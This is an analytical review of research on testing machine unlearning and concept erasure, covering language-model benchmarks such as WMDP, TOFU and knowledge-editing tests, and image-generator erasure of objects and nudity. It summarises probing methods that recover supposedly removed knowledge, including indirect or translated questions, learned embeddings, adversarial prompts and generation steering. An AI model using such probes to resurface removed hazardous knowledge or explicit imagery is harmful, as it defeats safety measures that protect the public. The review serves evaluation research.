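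BLUR's scores for combined prompts cover only the retained half of each answer, so they are evidence of damage but don't show whether the model still gave away what it was meant to forget. Hu and colleagues tested both halves in a smaller experiment. They had GPT-4o write 50 questions comparing Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, and put them to models that had unlearned only Harry Potter. Another model, o3-mini, graded each answer from 1 to 5 for containing nothing about Harry Potter, and again for being right about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers got a 5 for leaving out Harry Potter, but more than 80% got below 3 for accuracy about *The Lord of the Rings*.

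A good forgetting score could mean very little here. When asked how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power, the gradient-ascent model repeated the question and scored 5 for forgetting. The desired output is also unclear, as Hu and colleagues admit. Someone who had never heard of Harry Potter couldn't compare the two objects.

Researchers have already begun adapting methods to combined prompts. *SEPS* (2025) introduces a score for how well a model separates forgotten from retained material within one prompt, tests models with up to eight questions in a row, and proposes training on mixed prompts. The training raises the score substantially but slightly worsens forgetting and general usefulness. This may be a real improvement, since people do ask about several things at once. But a model trained and tested on mixed prompts has been prepared for the test in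 the same way as ECO's classifier, and only a format absent from its training could show whether the ability carries over.

### One word among the answers

Thaker and colleagues took WMDP's retain questions, which come from MMLU, and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget data. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct. The right answer was still among the options, so a model that knew it should have done as well as before.

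The unmodified Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better, presumably because an option about a virus is easy to rule out in most subjects. After RMU, accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to near guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every category. This damage shows that the small MMLU losses in RMU's published results depended on the test questions avoiding the forgotten vocabulary. We can't tell from it whether the hazardous knowledge is still in the model.

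The same change to the test did not lower the unmodified model's score, so the fragility came from the unlearning. If all tests of language models were this sensitive to reordered options or reworded questions, the unmodified model's score would have dropped too.

Hu and colleagues later repeated the swap with a list of terms from the forget data. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a loss of 11 points compared with the earlier 28, which suggests that "SARS-CoV-2" was an unusually strong trigger. Accuracy hardly changed for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Hu and colleagues suggest that these three methods make the forgotten terms improbable, so an option containing one becomes easier to reject. RMU scrambles activations, which can spread the damage to the rest of the question.

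### How little forget data the test requires

If RMU reacts mainly to vocabulary, it shouldn't need many documents. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that a random 5% of WMDP's forget data is enough. They trained Zephyr-7B on the full forget data and on random samples of it, then compared scores on the test questions.

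| Method and subject | Before (%) | Full forget data (%) | Random 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 64.7 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| NPO, biosecurity | 64.7 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 31.8 | 32.8 |

MMLU scores were also about the same with either amount of data. The small samples needed more training, however. RMU normally makes one pass over the full forget data, but Pal and colleagues needed more than 70 passes with only 1% of it. Choosing the documents by more elaborate methods worked little or no better than choosing them at random.

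They then had another language model pick out the words most closely tied to biosecurity and ran RMU on those words alone, in their original order. The resulting text is barely language and contains hardly any facts, but running RMU on it still produced most of the drop in the WMDP score.

Pal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the forget data, and suggest that the benchmark task, or the way people score it, is easier than it looks. The keyword experiment makes it hard to believe that the knowledge is so interconnected that removing a little of it removes the rest. A model trained on a string of disconnected technical terms has more likely learned to break down when it meets such terms, and WMDP's questions are full of them. In some cases, the performance lost by training on small samples also came back faster when Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on unrelated data, a weakness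 the test questions didn't reveal.

### Editing tests that give away the answer

Knowledge editing has its own standard test, and published methods often score close to 100% on it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this success comes from how the test is run. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it answers "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The tester usually repeats the exact question used for the edit. The tester also applies teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct answer piece by piece and checking at each point whether it would have produced the next piece. A model that would have started with some other name is still given "Horacio", and it gets half marks if it then adds "Coppola". The test stops where the correct answer ends, so anything the model would have written after that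 can't lower its score.

Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary question answering, in which the tester puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write an answer until it stops, and has another language model judge whether it is right. They tried six methods on three models, using two established sets of facts (ZsRE and CounterFact) and a new one, QAEdit, which they built from real questions that the models had got wrong. Average success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. Success fell sharply on the two older sets as well, so QAEdit's difficulty isn't the main cause.

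On a sample of 3,000 QAEdit questions, they changed the test one part at a time. Each row of their Llama-3-8B results keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | WISE (%) | GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
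| Judge instead of partial marks | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

ROME is Meng and colleagues' locate-then-edit method, and MEMIT is its successor for making many edits at once. WISE and GRACE store their edits in add-on modules. GRACE scores best under the usual test and worst in every later row. It seems to have tied the new answer so closely to the original prompt that adding an instruction before the prompt is enough to lose the answer.

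The 55.6% in the last row somewhat understates how often ROME's new fact is in place, because many of the answers that fail there begin correctly. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which would still have given a user the right name. But other answers went on to contradict themselves, for example by stating that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 2nd, and the usual test would have marked those as perfect.

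Making many edits one after another is much harder. After 1,000 edits, average success on QAEdit under the realistic test was 9.3%, and most of that came from a fine-tuning method that reached 40.5%. The average score on unrelated questions, which the edits should not have affected, was 21.3%.

### Is, and is not

A model can give the new answer to the edited question without learning the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows this by adding the word "not". One of the edits in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it gives the same completion for "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

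The way these methods work makes this unsurprising. They look for a change $\Delta$ to one layer's weights $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)\,k-m\rVert$$

where $k$ is the layer's input at the last word of the subject, "Darrieux", and $m$ is an output at that point that leads the model to write "English". (The full formula adds a term to protect other facts.) A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so $k$ depends only on the words up to "Darrieux". It is exactly the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not", and so is the edited layer's output at that word. Later steps could still take the "not" into account, but nothing in the edit trains them to do so.

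Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods on four sets of facts, with 2,000 edits each. After MEMIT edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on an expanded CounterFact, the model produced the new answer after "is" for 98.2% of the facts, and also after "is not" for 69.4%. They also negated the edit by training the model on "is not English", and the model then completed "is" with "English" 81.5% of the time.

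The paper overstates its results when it describes a complete collapse on all four sets. On one of them, WikiCounterfact, the same model gave the edited answer to negated prompts only 4% to 8% of the time, depending on the method. The size of the effect on the other sets also depends on how the unedited model handles negation. If it often completes "is not" with "French", then some of the failure comes from a weakness the model had before the edit.

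A true-or-false version of the test is more informative about removal, because the usual success rate records only whether the new fact appears, not what became of the old one. Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. When Qwen2.5-7B was edited with MEMIT and tested on the expanded CounterFact, direct completion succeeded 93.4% of the time, but the model answered that the edited statement was true only 37.3% of the time. A model that completes the sentence with "English" but then labels that statement false may well still retain "French". It could also simply tend to answer "false". The pattern has exceptions. With the EMMET method on the MQuAKE set, the model labeled 74.1% of the statements true but completed only 38.2% correctly. Liu and colleagues don't claim that a method that passed both tests would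 have changed the fact properly.

### The choice of metric changes the winner

Even with the same model, facts and edits, the result can depend on what counts as success. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scores four editors in several ways. LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights. The in-context editor puts the new facts in the prompt without changing the weights, and the retrieval editor does the same with only the facts that seem relevant. The scores below are for the model GPT-J on CounterFact.

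| Editor | Right answer more probable than the alternative (%) | Each piece of the answer is the most probable one (%) | Answer appears in generated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| Retrieval | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |
| In-context | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |
| No edit | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

MEMIT comes first on the left-hand measure and last among the editors on the middle one. (Pohl and colleagues write that it is also last on generated text, but their figures put LoRA lower.) The left-hand measure, which MEMIT's developers chose for CounterFact, is the easiest to do well on, because the right answer only has to score higher than one alternative, even if the model would never write it. This is a serious weakness when testing removal, because a model could rate "English" slightly above "French" and still give "French" in many of its sampled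 answers.

Searching for the answer in generated text has a different fault, because the answer can appear in an unrelated statement. One prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with "Rome" as the expected ending. The model wrote about the Italian parliament for several sentences, then mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 cases by hand and found that longer answers produced more of these false matches, which raised the retrieval editor's score in particular.

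On another test set, RippleEdits, which also tests whether a model keeps what it knew before, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% on generated text. All four editors scored lower, between 47.5% and 53.7%. Without the unedited model's score for comparison, their results could look like partial success.

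## Which questions do fixed language test sets leave out?

Most questions in the standard test sets name their subject, ask for a single fact and are in English. Chatbot users ask other kinds of questions too, and a model that fails the test questions may still answer others about the same facts. The missing questions fall into six types.

| What is missing | Usual probe | Probe left out |
|---|---|---|
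| Indirect questions with several steps | Who wrote *The Shining*? | Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance? |
| Other names for the same thing | Who is Stephen King's spouse? | Who is Stephen Edwin King's spouse? |
| Associations that never name the target | Which online retailer did Jeff Bezos found? | Which of these four facts is about the founder of Blue Origin? |
| Related content outside the forget data | A sentence from a novel | A sentence from fan fiction based on the novel |
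| Other languages | A question in English | The same question in Hindi |
| Other answer formats | Where was Stephen King born? | Stephen King was born in ___, Maine. |

These types overlap, since a question can be both indirect and in Hindi. Fixed test sets also leave out prompts that ask two questions at once, which Thaker and colleagues tried. Researchers have tested unlearned models on most of these types and usually found that some of the removed knowledge came back. Few of the studies report scores for a reference model, so it is often unclear how much came back.

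### Building questions from what the model knows

Shah and colleagues built a tool that generates indirect questions and alternative names. It starts from the unmodified model, so the questions cover facts that this model has learned.

1. The tester asks the model about a person, for example Stephen King: who he is, what he is known for and whom he is connected with. A language model breaks the answers into triplets, each made up of two things and the relation between them, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*).
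2. The tester then asks about the things that came up, such as *The Shining*, and adds those answers. The triplets form a graph, with things as points and relations as arrows. To keep it small, the tester follows up fewer points in each round: $b_i=b_0\,\alpha^i$ at depth $i$, with $\alpha$ below 1. With $\alpha=0.8$, the graphs for the famous people in RWKU had about 140 points on average at depth three.
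3. The model rates how relevant each triplet is to King, and the tester drops the irrelevant ones. The tester also asks the model whether two names refer to the same thing, so that "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King" share one point.
4. Paths through the graph become questions. One arrow gives "Who wrote *The Shining*?" Two arrows, from Jack Torrance to *The Shining* and on to King, give "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" Three arrows give a longer chain.

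Shah and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods, including several versions of gradient ascent and NPO, to Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the modified models on the generated questions.

| Steps in the question | Correct before unlearning (%) | Correct after, average of 12 methods (%) | After as a share of before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 20.1 | 20 |
| Two | 97.2 | 27.0 | 28 |
| Three | 84.1 | 33.9 | 40 |

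The unmodified model was less accurate on longer questions, but the models modified with each of the twelve methods became more accurate with every extra step. The averages for two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2, followed the same pattern.

Alternative names had a smaller effect. When the tester used another name for the entity linking the two steps of a question, average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.4%. It rose for every method, by between 1.2 and 5.2 points, while the unmodified model's accuracy hardly changed. Having the model work through the question step by step made no real difference.

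Shah and colleagues write that they used only questions the unmodified model could answer, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 84.1% on three-step questions. More seriously, they define successful removal as matching a reference model, but report neither a reference model's scores nor a guessing rate. They could easily have made a reference model for TOFU, where the averages were close (20.6%, 26.8% and 33.7%).

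The reference model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested on TOFU scored 16.9% with single answers. Their model and questions were different, but the figure suggests that a one-step score of about 20% could be mostly guessing. Guessing could also explain the three-step score, but only if it became much easier as the questions got longer. That could happen because longer questions contain more clues, but measuring the effect would require a reference model.

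### Why might indirect questions get through?

Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the route a model takes to answer a direct question and leaves other routes open. To look for these routes, they used PatchScopes, which translates a layer's activations into words, to see where in the network a name appears. For "The author of *The Shining* is", King's name appeared mostly in the intermediate layers. When they replaced the title with "the book with protagonist Jack Torrance", *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. If unlearning mostly damages the middle of the network, an answer that appears later might survive.

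This analysis only weakly supports the explanation. It covers one pair of questions in the unmodified model, so it may show where the answer normally emerges but not what unlearning did to it. Layers 12 to 32 also include much of the middle of the network. Shah and colleagues call their account a "candidate explanation" in the body of the paper, though they state it more confidently in the abstract.

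One of their own results also counts against this explanation. One of the twelve methods leaves the weights unchanged and only tells the model, in the prompt, that it no longer knows about the person. Accuracy under this method rose from 14.7% on one-step questions to 28.5% on three-step questions, much as it did under the others, and damage to the middle layers can't be the reason. The model may instead have learned, or been told, to withhold answers when a question is recognisably about the target, and indirect questions are harder to recognise. This explanation is simpler and fits all twelve methods. Running PatchScopes on the modified models, with many more questions, would help to decide between the two.

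### What the graph leaves out

The graph contains only what the tester can get the unmodified model to say during the initial questioning, so later questions won't test for any fact the model didn't mention then. The graphs contained the facts behind 78% of RWKU's probes but only 66% of TOFU's.

Shah and colleagues concede that the method works poorly for expert knowledge of the kind WMDP covers, because models answer questions about it inconsistently. This is a serious gap, since a missed leak of weapons knowledge could do the most harm. They also say that it works poorly when the forget data and retain data overlap heavily, as the Harry Potter books and fan pages about them do. Someone then has to decide by hand which facts the model should lose.

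Rebuilding the graph can give a different result, but each graph stays fixed once built. The modified model's answers don't affect what the tester asks next. In practice, the framework therefore produces a new static test set for each removal target, although Shah and colleagues call it dynamic. It also doesn't generate multiple-choice questions, the only format in WMDP, so a model could pass both tests without being asked the same kind of question about the same kind of knowledge.

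### Asking without the name

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) leaves the target's name out of its questions. Each question gives a fact about "the subject" and offers four more facts, and the model has to pick the one about the same person. If the subject founded the spaceflight company Blue Origin, the right choice is the fact about founding Amazon. The wrong choices are about people of the same gender and a similar generation, because models had used pronouns and dates to rule out options in earlier versions.

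Unmodified models also do worse on these questions. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 74% of the questions about well-known technology figures with the name included and 62% without it. To measure unlearning separately from this difficulty, Maharjan and Liu kept only the questions that the original model had solved by working out who the subject was, so the original model scores 100% on them. They then used three methods to make two models unlearn Elon Musk. Gradient difference, in the table below, is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on retain data.

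| Model and method | Correct about Musk, no name given (%) | Reasoning contains Musk's name (%) | Correct about related people, no name given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 58.4 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 68.8 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 64.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 38.9 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 40.0 | 2.5 | 52.0 |
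| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 35.0 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

Qwen scores at least 33 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Its written reasoning is even better evidence that some of the knowledge remains. Given a description of the Boring Company, a tunnelling firm, it wrote that Elon Musk had started the firm, then used his name to find the matching fact. A model is unlikely to produce the right name by luck in nine answers out of ten.

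Llama seems to have lost much more knowledge, with scores only 10 to 15 points above guessing. But its accuracy on related people also fell by about half or more, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.7 to between 27 and 82. Under NPO it did about equally badly on Musk and on everyone else, so the low score reflects general damage and is weak evidence of whether the method removed knowledge of Musk in particular.

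Maharjan and Liu conclude that unlearning creates an "illusion of forgetting", but their Qwen models hadn't convincingly appeared to forget even on an ordinary test. Maharjan and Liu scored answers to direct questions by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answers. Overlap started at 0.31 and fell only to 0.27 under gradient ascent and 0.28 under gradient difference. NPO lowered it to 0.11, but overlap on the retain questions fell almost as far, from 0.27 to 0.10. A standard test with both forget and retain questions would have raised doubts about all three models.

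The comparison changes the answer format as well as the name. The direct questions required a written answer, while the nameless ones were multiple-choice, and recognising a fact is usually easier than recalling it. Requiring written answers to the nameless questions would separate the two effects. This comparison has no reference model either.

Maharjan and Liu also unlearned five other people from Qwen with NPO. For the three less famous people in the full set of six, the model's reasoning never contained the name, but it still chose the right fact 60% to 90% of the time. They take this to mean that the model connects two facts about a person without identifying the person. This would be worrying for privacy, because a filter that looks for names would miss the connection. However, these percentages are probably based on very few questions, since the whole test has only about eight per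 lesser-known technology figure.

### Text related to the forget data

Whether a model that has unlearned a novel should also get worse at fan fiction based on it depends on what the developer promised to remove. A person who asks a company to delete a record may want only that record's influence gone, while a publisher may want the model to lose a novel's characters and plot as well as its text. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers often make the broader promise but test the model only on the text they used for unlearning.

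Jia and colleagues' first experiment doesn't support this well. They trained Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and related fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one of the novels. They scored sentences from that novel's fan fiction with a membership inference test based on the least probable words in each sentence. Sentences less similar to the novel, by the model's own embeddings, tended to look less forgotten. The researchers treat this as a failure of the test because the fan fiction builds on the novel. But the model had also been trained on the fan fiction, which they hadn't tried to unlearn, so a membership test should flag it.

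The main experiment avoids this problem by using newly generated sentences. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget data and looked for sentences that became more probable as a result, which suggests that the forget data teach something relevant to them. They kept the fluent ones that were far from the forget data in the embedding space. They did this for three models and three kinds of forget data, unlearned each with NPO and RMU, and applied seven measures of forgetting. For each of the 126 combinations they computed

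$$d=\frac{\text{mean score on new sentences}-\text{mean score on forget data}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

where a higher score means that the measure finds less forgetting. They called a measure inconsistent if $d$ was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and this was the case in 61.1% of the combinations. That figure includes differences in both directions, which a count of their published results separates.

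| Forget data | New sentences look less forgotten | New sentences look more forgotten | Combinations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 42 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 42 |
| WMDP biosecurity | 15 | 7 | 42 |

The result is strong for the novel but much weaker for the other two. For the biosecurity data, almost a third of the inconsistent results go the opposite way from the paper's main claim. The differences also generally shrank, some to almost nothing, when Jia and colleagues allowed the new sentences to be closer to the forget data.

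Even for the novel, the new sentences may look remembered because of how they were written and chosen. A model wrote them, and Jia and colleagues selected them partly because the original model assigned them high probability. Several of the seven measures count high probability as a sign of remembering, so a model might score badly on these sentences even if it retained nothing from the novel.

Scoring the same sentences with a model trained on only the other eleven novels would show how much this matters. Jia and colleagues rule out retraining because they say it takes too much compute for large models, but here it would have taken about as much fine-tuning as they had already done. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that a forgetting score depends on which sentences the tester picks, but weaker evidence that the novel's content survived.

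### Other languages

The evidence on languages is better in this respect, because two of the studies compare the modified model with a reference model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used translations of TOFU from their earlier paper, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They had a model unlearn 10% of the invented authors in one language, then asked about the same authors in others. The score is TOFU's p-value, and Lizzo and Heck counted anything above 0.1 as a pass. These are their results for Llama 3:

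| Language of the questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $2\times10^{-15}$ | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | $4\times10^{-13}$ | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | $9\times10^{-17}$ | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi in its own script | $8\times10^{-17}$ | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | $8\times10^{-12}$ | 0.174 | 0.090 |

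After a model unlearns facts about the authors in English, it passes the unlearning test in English, Spanish and Italian but fails in Hindi script. A developer who tested only the first three languages would have reported success. The model also passes when the Hindi is written in Latin letters, so the script matters as well as the language. When the unlearning is done in Hindi, the model passes only in Hindi script.

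A p-value of 0.040 is still far closer to a pass than the score before unlearning. It also shows only that the modified model differs from the reference model, which could be due to damage as well as residual knowledge. After unlearning in English, the model's general usefulness score in Hindi script fell from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage may be part of the explanation. Lizzo and Heck used only their own method, the only one of seven that passed in English, and they acknowledge that the size of the effect may differ for other methods.

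In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) varied the language in which a model learned facts separately from the language in which it unlearned them. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset in one of five languages, then used preference optimization to make it unlearn 1% of those authors. An automatic classifier checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. When the model learned the facts in Turkish, it scored 99 on Turkish questions. Unlearning in Turkish cut that to 4, but unlearning in English left it at 44, and unlearning in German, Chinese or Russian left it between 70 and 83. Facts learned in English persisted even more, with the model scoring 93 at first and at least 76 after unlearning in any of the other four languages.

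Xiang and colleagues compare these scores with those of the model before unlearning, not with those of a reference model. Guessing is unlikely to explain the results, though, because models that had learned the facts in other languages scored only 4 to 10 on the Turkish questions. These low scores also mean that a model taught a fact in one language often can't give it in another, so switching languages doesn't always reveal a hidden fact. The larger danger in this experiment is that a developer will unlearn and test a fact in English when the model learned it in Turkish.

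The training data for real models often states the same fact in many languages. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this by training Llama-3.1-8B on facts about recent events in ten languages. They then used unlearning methods to remove some of those facts in one language. They paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar fact to be kept, such as facts about Hurricane Helene and Hurricane Milton, and asked about each in four wordings per language. They also trained a reference model on only the facts to be kept. With the six unlearning methods they tested, forgetting remained incomplete across the other languages.

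Shao and colleagues then reversed the goal and tried to make the model lose a fact in one language but keep it in the other nine. They describe this as a test of control, since a fact the model can still give in nine languages hasn't been removed. The forgetting spread to languages where the model should have kept the fact.

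## What do fixed prompts miss in image generators?

An image generator that no longer responds to the name "Mickey Mouse" may still draw him when asked for the Disneyland mouse mascot. A user can also describe his features (round black ears, white gloves, red shorts) or give the model a picture to start from. Fixed lists of prompts contain few such descriptions and no starting pictures. Testers also need to determine whether a mouse in red shorts is Mickey Mouse, and they usually use a program for this because there are thousands of pictures to check.

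Lucky guesses matter less with image generators than with language models. A model that was never trained on images of a tench, a freshwater fish, is unlikely to draw one by chance. But some inputs already contain the concept, so a model might reproduce it without ever having learned it.

Erasure often starts from a single word, and the effect may not reach related words. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase "nudity" and measured how much the model's internal predictions changed for different words. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". On a set of ordinary prompts that always produced nudity in the original model, the erased model still produced it 20.4% of the time. An automated search for more effective wordings raised this to 76.1%.

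### Prompts, embeddings and encoded pictures

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of input in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten everyday concepts, such as airplane, cat and truck, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator. They used ESD, UCE (unified concept editing), which rewrites the layers connecting the prompt to the picture in one calculation, and Receler, which trains the model against adversarial prompts during erasure. For each concept, they generated 150 pictures from five plain prompts and checked for the concept with a program that locates named objects.

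They also tried two inputs that aren't text, learned embeddings and inverted latents. An image generator turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A learned embedding is a list that the tester fits to a reference picture, so that it works like a new word for what the picture shows. An inverted latent is a picture that the tester has converted back into the kind of noise the model starts from. The tester can prepare either input on the erased model or on the original. Someone without the erased model's weights can only use the original.

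| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, prepared on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, prepared on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, prepared on the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, prepared on the erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

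The unmodified model drew the concept in 96.1% of pictures with ordinary prompts. None of the three methods completely removed the concepts even with those prompts, but ESD failed far more often in the other tests.

Receler looks equally good on average with ordinary and adversarial prompts only because changes for individual concepts offset each other. Adversarial prompts raised its rate for automobiles from 50.7% to 78.9%, while its rates for cats, deer and horses fell to zero. The 14.8% average therefore doesn't show how poorly Receler removed automobiles.

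The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an encoded picture of an airplane contains information about an airplane, so a model that had never learned the concept might also be able to rebuild the picture. The three methods score within two points of each other, so this probe can't distinguish them.

When the prompt named the concept instead of being empty, the rate fell from 92.9% to 57.5% for ESD and from 94.4% to 59.7% for Receler. Naming an object should normally make a generator more likely to draw it, so the drop suggests that these methods act largely through the prompt and that much of the ability to draw the object remains when the prompt doesn't trigger them.

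Learned embeddings raise a similar doubt, because people also use them to teach a generator about things it has never seen. Part of the 91% for ESD may therefore come from new information in the reference pictures. Testing the same embeddings on a reference model would show how much, but Weng and colleagues didn't have one.

### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a model might fail to draw a concept that has been erased. In guidance-based avoidance, a form of suppression, the prompt steers the model away from the concept. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept however it is steered. An ordinary prompt can't show which has happened, because either kind of model responds to "a picture of a church" with a picture of something else.

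The tests covered seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artistic styles. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit to catch embeddings that would bring the concept back. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then trains the model against them. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to generate the concept more readily, then applies the opposite change to the original. The two versions of ESD differ in how much of the network they retrain, and ESD-x retrains only the layers that take in the prompt.

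One probe has the original model do the first 10 of 50 steps, then gives the unfinished picture to the erased model. Another adds extra noise during generation so that the model explores more possibilities, repeats this over several runs, and keeps the picture most like the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept.

| Method | Ordinary prompt (%) | Learned embedding (%) | Unfinished picture (%) | Extra noise (%) |
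|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to succeed almost completely, so a tester would have little reason to choose one over another. With learned embeddings, their results range from 0.6% to 71.2%. ESD-u and UCE differ by 3.4 points with ordinary prompts and by almost 40 with learned embeddings.

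Gradient ascent resists nearly every attempt to recover the erased concept, but it also damages the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts, so part of its resistance may be general damage. Avoidance and destruction are better understood as the ends of a scale than as separate categories. STEREO holds up well against attacks that use embeddings or noise, but when it finishes pictures the original model started, the erased concept appears in a fifth of them. The task-vector method scores low throughout the table, yet when Lu and colleagues hid part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and asked the erased model to fill it in, the result was recognisable.

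The filling-in test has a scoring problem. The classifier processed the whole picture, including the part that was never hidden, and that part may be enough for it to recognise the concept, whatever the model paints in the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for every method, compared with 77.7% for the unmodified model.

Testers often run an image generator with a sampler that adds no randomness after the starting noise, much like greedy decoding in a language model. When Lu and colleagues used a standard random sampler instead, the classifier recognised the erased concept in 13.0% of cases for ESD-u, compared with 1.0% with ordinary prompts in the main test. If they kept the best of several runs here too, some of the increase comes from the extra attempts.

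They also argue mathematically that adding noise gives the concept a positive probability of reappearing. But they assume in this argument that some trace of the concept survives in the model, so the argument can't be evidence that one does.

### Searching the generation path

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, stops looking for better prompts and asks how hard the model has to be pushed, during generation, to produce the erased concept. Let $A$ be the event that the finished picture contains it. The ideal measure is

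$$B=-\log P(A)$$

which is near zero if the model usually draws the concept and large if it almost never does. A theorem from probability theory makes $B$ equal to the lowest average cost of steering the model so that it always ends in $A$. In practice, Zhu adds a push $u_t$ at each step $t$ and looks for the pushes with the smallest total

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2\,\Delta t$$

that still produce the concept, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. Zhu calls this total the barrier. The search leaves the weights unchanged. Two separate recognition programs have to agree that the concept has appeared, because a search aimed at only one of them can end in a picture that merely fools it.

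To check whether the barrier matters in practice, Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from each model with direct prompts and counted the leaks with other detectors. The nudity test included safe latent diffusion (SLD), which steers the model during generation without changing its weights. Zhu also ran the 931 sexual prompts from I2P, a prompt set that Schramowski and colleagues introduced together with SLD.

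| Method | Barrier | Leaks with explicit prompts (%) | Leaks with I2P prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | near 0 | 85.5 | 14.1 |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4 | at least 8.0 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With explicit prompts, SLD does hardly better than the unmodified model, which produced nudity 88.2% of the time. A developer who tested SLD only on I2P would see a rate of 14.1%. Part of the gap arises because I2P's prompts are less explicit and would draw less nudity from any model. Zhu describes the methods that change the weights as stable across the two lists, but the rate for ESD, one of those methods, is five times as high with explicit prompts, close to SLD's sixfold difference.

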